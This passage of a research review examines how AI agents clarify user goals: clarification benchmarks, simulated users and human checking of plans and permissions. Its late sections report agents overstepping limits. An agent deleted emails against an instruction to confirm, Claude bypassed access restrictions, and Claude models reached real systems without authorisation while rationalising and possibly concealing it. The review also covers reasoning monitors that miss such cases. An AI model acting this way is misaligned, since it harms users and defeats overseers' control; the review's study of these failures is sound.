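An agent can get a task right without finding out everything the user wanted, so Zhang and colleagues split the score in two. The *earned* part comes from tasks in which the agent learned every hidden requirement before submitting its answer, and the *inferred* part comes from the rest. In shopping, Just Ask scored 19.2 earned points and 31.4 inferred points, so more than half of its score came from tasks in which it never learned the whole goal. The agent that took notes on its questions scored 28.9 earned points and 26.0 inferred points.

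An agent can have good reasons for its guess about what a person wants, so a correct guess isn't necessarily luck. But a guess based on what most people want is likely to be wrong for someone who wants something unusual.

Learning more of the goal doesn't always produce a better result. One method, CTA, asks a question whenever it estimates that the benefit of the answer will outweigh the drawbacks of asking. It learned the whole goal in 48% of shopping tasks, compared with 34% for Just Ask, yet it scored slightly lower (53.2 against 54.8). It also finished with the least patience left of any agent, so it had less room to recover from a rejected proposal.

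Belief Graph, which maps the uncertain parts of a goal and asks about the one that seems to matter most, did worse on shopping tasks than an agent that asked nothing. Only 29% of its questions there were about a requirement that was still hidden, and it learned the whole goal in 14% of tasks. Two wasted questions use up as much of the user's patience as one rejected proposal, but the agent would at least have learned from a rejection that it was wrong. Belief Graph did better than the silent agent in both service tests.

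The researchers repeated the main comparison with GPT-5.5 and models from three other developers. Just Ask beat the silent agent in all 15 combinations of model and test. GPT-5.5 gained the most from the full set of techniques. In retail, its score rose from 48.9% without questions to 68.8% with Just Ask and 79.6% with the note-taking agent. In shopping, though, GPT-5.5 did worse with the note-taking agent than with Just Ask. More of its questions were on target, but it learned the whole goal less often.

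### Restoring missing details in software tasks

An older experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), includes all three runs. It used GPT-4o to reduce each of 500 software problem reports to a vague summary. An agent then tried to fix the problem with the full report, with the summary alone, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. All three runs used the same tests to judge the result, so the second and third differ mainly in the agent's exchange with the simulated user.

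The exchange helped all six models, raising the number of problems they solved by up to 74%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with full reports. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models are now old, but the study's design is still one of the clearest because it shows both how much performance dropped when details were missing and how much of that loss the questions recovered.

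The gains are probably larger than an agent would achieve by itself. In this part of the experiment, the instructions told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask. When the agents could choose, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the vague summaries under a neutral prompt and 18% under one that strongly encouraged questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The summaries were also vaguer than most naturally incomplete reports, which tend to keep some error messages or code, so the agents had more missing information to recover by asking.

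The simulated user could also tell the agent which files to change. A real person reporting a problem may not know this, and the agent could have found it in the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained the file locations in only 9% of tasks, so they made little difference to its overall results. DeepSeek-V2 obtained them in 31% of tasks and solved 13% of those. It solved 5% of the remaining tasks, a lower rate than with no user at all.

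### When requirements arrive one at a time

Few people have a complete report ready and wait for questions about it. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user that behaves more like the senior developers in a collection of real coding sessions. The simulated user opens with a short, vague request, reads the agent's code after each attempt, and brings up requirements one at a time. In one session, it asks for a way to carry several streams of data over a single network connection and approves the agent's plan. It then asks that a function return an error and requests different configuration settings and six counters with exact names, among other things.

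The researchers compared this with the original version of each of the 75 tasks, which states every requirement at the start. They used the same tests for both versions.

| Model | Complete instructions | Gradual disclosure | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times |
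| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 2.1 times |

Success roughly halved for the two strongest models. They usually found out what the user wanted, since their code eventually addressed more than 90% of each task's goals on average. In an analysis of 287 failed attempts, the most common causes were technical errors and stated requirements that the agent never carried out, each accounting for about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% came from flaws in the benchmark, where the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement.

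An agent can therefore learn the goal through conversation and still do worse than if it had received the goal all at once. It has to revise code it has already written and remember an instruction from many messages ago. Kimi K2.6 had a different problem. It usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before receiving the rest.

These results don't show that asking does harm. *SWE-INTERACT* has no run in which the agent receives only the vague request, so it can't show how much the exchange helped compared with working from that request alone. Its results are a good reason for people to write down all their requirements at the start if they can, but an administrator who hasn't thought of the payment scripts yet can't do that.

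### Trials with people

In October 2026, M R, Cherep and colleagues reported a preregistered trial with people, comparing two assistants that both ask questions (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*). They found that a small Qwen model trained to ask good questions helped people describe a picture more accurately, with fewer answers.

For the training, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs and had a language model break each one into separate facts, such as the colour of a car. They hid between 1 and 15 of these facts and turned the others into a short request. A simulated user who had the whole description answered the assistant's questions without volunteering anything. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and another model checked which hidden facts it contained. The reward was

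r = (hidden facts in the final description) / (all hidden facts)

The researchers trained the assistant with reinforcement learning. They ran 32 conversations for each request and rewarded those that scored above the average for that request. If a fact was so easy to guess that every conversation recovered it, it gave none of them an advantage, so the assistant learned mostly from facts that only some of its questions brought out.

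Tests with simulated users isolate the effect of asking questions. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% of the hidden facts and the original model 14.8%. With a patient user and one question allowed per hidden fact, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% and the original model 27.7%. Being allowed to ask raised recovery by 13 points for the original model and 65 for the trained one, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the questions. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less.

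The study with people included 76 participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote a description, which an image generator used to make a single picture. Each participant did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the original model, in random order.

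| Average per round | Trained assistant | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0160 | 0.0085 |
| Questions answered | 2.81 | 4.90 |
| Words exchanged | 267 | 195 |
| Time | 7 min 20 s | 8 min 54 s |

The similarity score comes from a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The maximum score is 1. After the researchers adjusted for the photograph and the number of answers, the trained assistant's advantage was 0.0141 (95% confidence interval 0.0045 to 0.0237). This is statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that a higher score doesn't prove people were more satisfied.

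M R and colleagues suggest that people answered fewer questions because they felt they had already said enough. The questions were also about 21 words longer than the original model's and drew longer answers, so people may have grown tired of answering sooner. Either way, the round took about a minute and a half less.

The study had no comparison group whose assistant couldn't ask questions. The gains in the table are relative to the picture that the participant's first request would have produced by itself. But the assistant also rewrote the request, and that alone could have changed the picture. People who knew that no questions were coming might also have written a fuller first request. Because participants could look at the photograph throughout, the study doesn't cover people who are still working out what they want.

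Some experiments described earlier come closer to comparing asking with not asking. Programmers in Fakhoury and colleagues' study picked the correct program about twice as often after judging two tests, and people's answers to ClarifyGPT's questions also led to more correct programs. Both studies were small, with 15 and 10 participants. Wen and colleagues' larger trial also included a group that was asked no questions, but its design doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the editable panel.

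### Do simulated users behave like people?

If simulated users are more helpful than real ones, tests that use them will overstate what an agent can learn by asking. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Questions to Decisions* by having people and a language model play the same role, the *operator*. In their benchmark, Ask2Decide, released in November 2026, an agent plans work such as deliveries or nursing shifts. The operator knows facts that are missing from the records, for example that one driver has to be back by 10:00. The operator answers questions and can reject the agent's plan.

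Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent had submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary language model in the same role left out the fact in 7% of its replies. The people's replies were about a third shorter than the model's.

The participants had the facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan, so ignorance doesn't explain these omissions. However, they were playing a role and had no real deliveries to make. The rules also limited them to answering questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle, and some may have held back the fact for that reason. A dispatcher who needs a working plan before the drivers leave might volunteer more.

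The agent's first plans were impossible to carry out more often when a language model played the operator (48.5%) than when people did (32.9%), even though the model was more forthcoming. After up to two revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. An unrealistic user can therefore make an agent's first plans look less feasible and its final plans slightly more feasible. The difference in the average quality of the final plans could be due to chance.

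Tang and colleagues then built a second simulated operator that rejects, hints and explains about as often as the participants did. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan. Averaged over 11 measures, including length and the number of facts per reply, it differed from the participants about half as much as the ordinary language model did. But they built it partly from the sessions they compared it with, so it may resemble other people less closely.

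Simulated users can also give a misleading picture of why tasks fail. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated and human users, attributed 48.9% of failures with simulated users to the agent. With human users, it attributed 24.5% to the agent and 62.2% to the user. Agents chose the right action but got its details wrong in 23.2% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the group of human users, and the rate was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The rate for simulated users was 32.2%, which doesn't show this variation between groups.

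Predicting what a particular person wants is even harder. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user's corrections with 357 real ones that five AI researchers had made to coding agents. The simulated corrections reflected the same preference as the real ones about two-thirds of the time.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. As the user, GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's code more often and gave more detailed criticism than Opus 4.7 did. With 75 tasks per run, some of the difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the gain from plain questions in the Drift-Bench++ shopping test.

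Ambig-SWE's simulated user gives any relevant detail on request, which probably makes asking look more useful than it would be with people. The default simulated user in Drift-Bench++ hints at what is wrong for only 30% of the proposals it rejects, which by a rough comparison makes it less forthcoming than the participants in Ask2Decide. Zhang and colleagues tested their simulated users' personalities and found that judges could tell an evasive user from a decisive one by their messages. This shows that the personalities are distinct, but not that they resemble real people.

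### Finding the facts that matter

Ask2Decide also measures whether an agent asks about the right things. Some missing facts change the best plan and others don't, and a program that calculates the best plan can tell them apart. It gives each plan x a loss ℓ(x), which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that nobody could carry out. A plan that would work but falls short of the best gets a loss in between. The value of asking about a fact is then

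Δ = min over x of max[ℓ(x) if the fact is false, ℓ(x) if the fact is true]

Δ is the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the agent never found out whether the fact is true. If the same plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the question is useless. In one task, a company blends ingredients into sweets. A rise in the price of glucose syrup cuts its profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so Δ is 0. A rise in the price of maltose changes the best blend, and Δ is 0.093.

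The researchers paired many of the useful facts with similar facts that don't affect the plan. In a ride-planning task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. An agent that asks about everything would find useful and irrelevant facts equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should find more of the useful ones.

They tested four models on all 43 tasks with the more realistic simulated operator. The table shows what happened before each model submitted its first plan, except for the number of questions, which covers the whole task.

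| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Useful facts it asked about | Look-alikes it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the failures in the table come from missing information. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. Like *SWE-INTERACT*, this comparison shows how much worse models do when they have to ask than when they get complete instructions, but it doesn't show how much asking helps compared with not asking. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions and did worst, though other differences between the models could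 also explain its result.

The three models that asked regularly covered a larger share of the useful facts than of the look-alikes, but only by 5 to 12 percentage points, and the gap nearly disappeared on 17 larger tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and covered 24% of the useful facts and 21% of the look-alikes. The operator's rule against general questions makes finding useful facts harder than it might be in an office, where "Is there anything else I should know?" sometimes gets a helpful answer. But the agents had a solver that could have calculated which facts would change the plan, and they evidently made little use of it to choose their questions.

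Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which gave them another chance to find the problem. With these revisions, GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it still asked almost nothing. The other three models' losses fell from between 0.60 and 0.82 to between 0.42 and 0.45. Scoring only the final plans would have hidden most of the difference in how well the models asked. Outside a test, an agent gets to revise only if somebody notices the mistake before the agent carries out the plan. On the larger tasks, revising helped little, and the average loss of the final plans was still between 0.77 and 0.82.

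## Do people notice a misunderstanding when it is shown to them?

A restatement or a plan preview prevents a mistake only if the person reads it and sees what is wrong. An administrator who has just told the agent what "old" means may feel that it now understands, and so look less closely at the list of accounts it is about to delete. In November 2026, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment on this effect in *Is That Clear?*

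### An experiment with planted mistakes

The 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with a chat assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and for each part a written brief stated one firm requirement and left one preference open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

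Half of the participants got an answer straight away. For the other half, the assistant first asked about preferences in two of the three parts and followed their choices in its answer. Everyone received one sound answer and two that each broke a requirement. For participants who had answered questions, one broken requirement was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the remaining part. For instance, the assistant might respect a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but propose one that would take two weeks to arrive.

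Participants were told to judge each answer against the brief, which stayed on the screen, but they were not told to expect mistakes. They could accept the answer unchanged or select paragraphs and write what they wanted changed.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
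| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in how often people named the fault. When the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty answers and named the fault in 23% of cases. When it was in the other part, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37% of cases.

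The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they later reported noticing a fault (50% without questions, 40% with them), how often they opened the assistant's sources, or how much they trusted the assistant in general. The experiment therefore doesn't show that questions make people notice fewer faults overall, though it may have been too small to detect a modest drop.

The questions also raised acceptance of sound answers by about as much as acceptance of faulty ones, so people became more willing to accept answers in general but no worse at telling good ones from bad. Some of that willingness was justified, because without questions the assistant had to pick the open preferences at random, which gave people more reason to request changes unrelated to the fault. They requested such changes in 19% of answers without questions and 11% with them. For the faulty paragraph alone,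 acceptance rose from 57% to 66%, which was not significant. Better evidence that people checked less carefully is that they spent less time even on sound answers and missed more faults in the parts they had just discussed.

### Why might a question make people check less?

Zheng and colleagues base their main explanation on Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. When an assistant asks about something and its answer reflects the reply, the person has evidence that it understood. That part of the task then feels settled, even though the exchange covered only the preference and not the deadline. General trust didn't rise, which fits this explanation, because people seem to have felt only that this particular task was in hand.

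The answer's content could also explain the result. A paragraph that follows someone's own choice looks carefully written, whereas the paragraph about the third part followed a randomly chosen preference. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the conversation, but testing an assistant that matched people's preferences without asking about them would help. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options, but that doesn't explain why they felt less need to double-check.

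Even people who noticed a fault didn't always act on it. They kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong. They gave these reports after the researchers had explained the faults, so some may have remembered noticing more than they actually had.

The researchers prepared all the answers in advance and gave both groups' answers the same number of faults, so the study can't measure the main benefit of a clarifying question, that it can lead to a better answer. Participants also had no personal stake in the locks or the trips. The questions were only about preferences, and a question about the deadline itself might instead have drawn attention to it.

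### Plans that look right

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied a similar problem with plan previews in *Plan-Then-Execute*. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, wrote plans for six tasks, including exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. The 248 participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out.

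Participants who could only read the plans evidently could not tell the flawed ones from the correct ones, since they trusted both about 87% of the time. Some of this trust was harmless, because the agent completed one of the flawed plans correctly in about three-quarters of attempts. He et al. suggest that the clear, orderly layout made every plan look plausible. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

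Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing helped with the currency task, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent would have carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit got it. Editing made correct plans worse. All three had scored 5 out of 5 for quality, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. With no further intervention, the share of people whose alarms ended up right fell from 95% to 75%.

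These people could rewrite a step but couldn't see what action the agent would turn it into, so they had no way to test an edit. Intervening during the work helped more in the trip-planning task, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. Being able to overrule the agent raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. But most people still missed the problem, and being involved in either stage made people less confident in the agent.

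Today's models write much better plans, so people would probably have fewer flaws to find. People would also have more chances to make a good plan worse, and less reason to read it closely.

### Approval out of habit

People don't always read what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) includes a survey of software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a smaller sample of 16 agent users, of whom three read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away.

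Some of this is a sensible way to save effort. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. But the prompts often contain little information for users to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

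People without technical backgrounds also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching actions.

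A second group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions outside the task. In 56 of these prompts, the agent asked to do something the participant had earlier said it should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Still, they felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

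Yan's comparison between the groups is imperfect because people with rules saw only the requests that their own rules required them to review. Also, not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people in that group who were asked to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and many travellers would welcome such a call. It is harder to explain in this way why 17 of 23 people also let the agent read private messages.

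In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. Participants readily found the problem when the agent's code failed visibly. When the code contained a defect that the available tests didn't catch, they often missed it and remained confident. They ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A misunderstood goal is usually more like this second kind of mistake, because an agent can do the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong accounts, without causing an error.

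### Showing consequences instead of commands

One remedy is to tell people what an action will lead to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

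Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a limit that the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
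| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

According to the last prompt in the invoice case, the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The prompt didn't indicate whether this broke the user's limits, so the person still had to decide that.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the prompts became fuller. In real use, far fewer than half of all requests would be unsafe, so people would have less reason to stay alert.

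For the test accounts, a statement of this kind might read, "This will remove nine accounts that the nightly payment check used yesterday." The agent can write this only if it has checked what uses the accounts. A wrong statement could mislead the administrator more than the command alone would.

### Highlighting assumptions

An agent can also list the choices it made where the request did not specify what to do. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) developed this idea through three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In the first, 12 people used a web agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the people affected noticed.

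The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who missed errors often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged people to judge the answer by the process, because it showed little else.

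Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the specification and tested it with another group of 12. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the ordinary display. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain. Even so, a list of assumptions, like a clarifying question, could make the work look as though someone had already checked it.

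### Choosing between concrete outcomes

It is easy to press "Approve" without thinking. If the agent offers two outcomes and marks neither as the default, the person has to compare them. For example, the administrator could choose between deleting all 412 accounts, including the nine that scripts use, and deleting only the other 403. The difference between the options shows where the misunderstanding might be.

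*Options, Not Clicks* tested a version of this for permissions. Its tool, Conleash, offers people specific limits on the agent's actions, instead of only "Allow Once" or "Always Allow". People granted limited permissions 46% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the usual buttons. This shows that people will use specific options if they see them, but not that they choose the right ones. Fakhoury and colleagues' study is more direct evidence, because judging test cases helped programmers pick the correct program.

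But if the agent has never considered scripts, both options will include the nine accounts, and the administrator may lose the payment check even after choosing carefully.

### Checking only where it pays

If people have limited attention, agents should ask them to check less often and at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* In interviews, they found that people who discover a mistake tend to trace it back to the step where it began, correct it and have the agent redo everything that followed. Checking at every step wastes the person's time, but if they check only at the end, the agent may have to redo most of its work.

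Suppose a task has ten one-minute steps, each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a mistake spoils all later steps. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat about 2.4 minutes of work on average, assuming the repeated steps go right. A second check after step five reduces this to 1.4 minutes, so it saves time if it takes less than a minute. But this assumes the person spots every mistake. If they spot only half of them at the halfway point, the extra check saves only about 30 seconds.

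Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise expected total time, and tested it with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. But the model minimises only time, and a deletion that takes a second can do lasting damage. For the test accounts, the most valuable check is just before the deletion, even if the agent would have little work to repeat.

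*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that no product used screening by risk, the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and few interruptions. Most approval prompts in products showed a raw command on a single line.

### Can each side correct the other?

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant's question can weaken the person's later check, which would mean that the two safeguards in two-way clarification are not independent.

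In an experiment, people accepted 39% of faulty answers when the assistant asked no questions and 52% when it did. These rates roughly imply that questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the faulty answers before people accept fewer of them overall. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers are faulty when it asks nothing. People then accept a faulty answer 7.8% of the time. If questions halve the share of faulty answers, that figure falls to 5.2%, but if they reduce the share only to 18%, it rises to 9.4%. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, so the real threshold could be quite different.

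A good question can easily meet that standard for the detail it asks about, but may not for the rest of the request, such as the lock's delivery date, which the question does nothing to improve. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants run their own extra checks on the parts they have asked about. They also suggest that, after answering, the assistant could ask the person to compare the answer with a specific requirement. They have not tested either idea.

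The person's corrections can also make a plan worse, as they did with the good plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*. An agent that receives an edited plan should therefore check it against the original request and raise any conflict before acting. For example, if the administrator deletes the step "export a backup" because the plan looks too long, the agent should ask whether they meant to skip the backup.

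## Does the assistant's stated goal match what it acts on?

An agent can tell an administrator that it will delete only accounts unused for a year, and then delete others. The agreed limit may no longer be in the text the agent is working from, or the agent may have put finishing the job ahead of it. The agent may also choose accounts by a different rule from the one it describes, without having been trained to mislead. Or training may have given it a separate objective and taught it to hide it. The administrator can't detect any of these problems by reading the restatement or plan preview more carefully, because the text correctly states the agreed limit.

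### An instruction lost during the work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting her messages anyway. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). It is unclear how much she lost. A speaker at an industry conference said the agent had deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

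The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and she said the agent lost her instruction during *context compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the software around the model replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model continues without that instruction. The small test inbox may never have filled the space, in which case weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem.

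When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This seems to conflict with her explanation that the instruction was gone. But her question repeated the rule, so the model could have agreed with her whether or not it still had the original message. Breunig argues more generally in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

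If Yue had asked for a restatement at the start, it would probably have been correct. A second one just before the first deletion would have been more likely to expose the loss, but it would still have relied on the agent to stop and give it. It is safer to keep the rule outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it. Yue could have given the agent an email login that allowed it to read messages but not delete them. The administrator can do the same with the database, and can store the list of accounts that scripts use in a file that a separate program checks before every deletion.

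### When the task outweighs the limit

Agents also bypass limits they can still see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, some on US government websites, in which Claude took unintended actions. For example, it reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

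These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Claude does this. The study that found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of runs does give a rate, but for tasks designed to tempt them. Many of the limits in Anthropic's report also came from a website or a tool, so Claude wasn't necessarily breaking an agreement with a user. The concern for two-way clarification is that an agent may treat an agreed limit in the same way, as an obstacle to finishing the job. If the database refuses to delete an account because another system depends on it, the administrator needs to hear about the refusal, because it is the last warning before the agent finds another way to delete the account.

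### Explanations that miss the real cause

A person can test an explanation without trusting whoever gave it, because it predicts what would happen if the stated reason changed. Let A be the agent's action and X the reason it gives. If X really drives A, then

P(A | X) − P(A | X changed)

should be well above zero. Suppose the agent says that it selects accounts by last login. The administrator can copy the database, change only the creation dates and ask for the list again. If the list changes, creation dates matter too, whatever the agent says.

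In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a long, orderly account of how a model reached its answer can leave out what decided it.

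The cause can also be a process the model cannot describe. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Nothing suggests it was trying to deceive. The model learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers, but it learned to explain addition from text people wrote about their own method. An agent could likewise give the usual definition of an unused account while selecting accounts in some other way.

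However, models' descriptions of themselves can be partly accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, and further training made their reports more accurate. The researchers could check the reports because they had set the weights themselves, but nobody knows the right answers for an assistant in ordinary use.

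### What Claude said it believed

In 2026, Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' account of their own beliefs. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In their reasoning, the models often described the systems as simulated, and in July Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models being mistaken about where they were. In September, it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

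The investigators re-ran the model from several points in the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and varied the evidence it saw. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

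It is hard to say whether this was an honest error. When investigators questioned the model afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see the answer. That looks more like concealment than error, but the model's answers were inconsistent, and measurements of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements didn't match its internal state.

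The stated belief also matters for software that monitors agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on the incidents, and they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because its reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was at risk. This approach may become less effective as models write down less of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

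### Searching for a hidden objective

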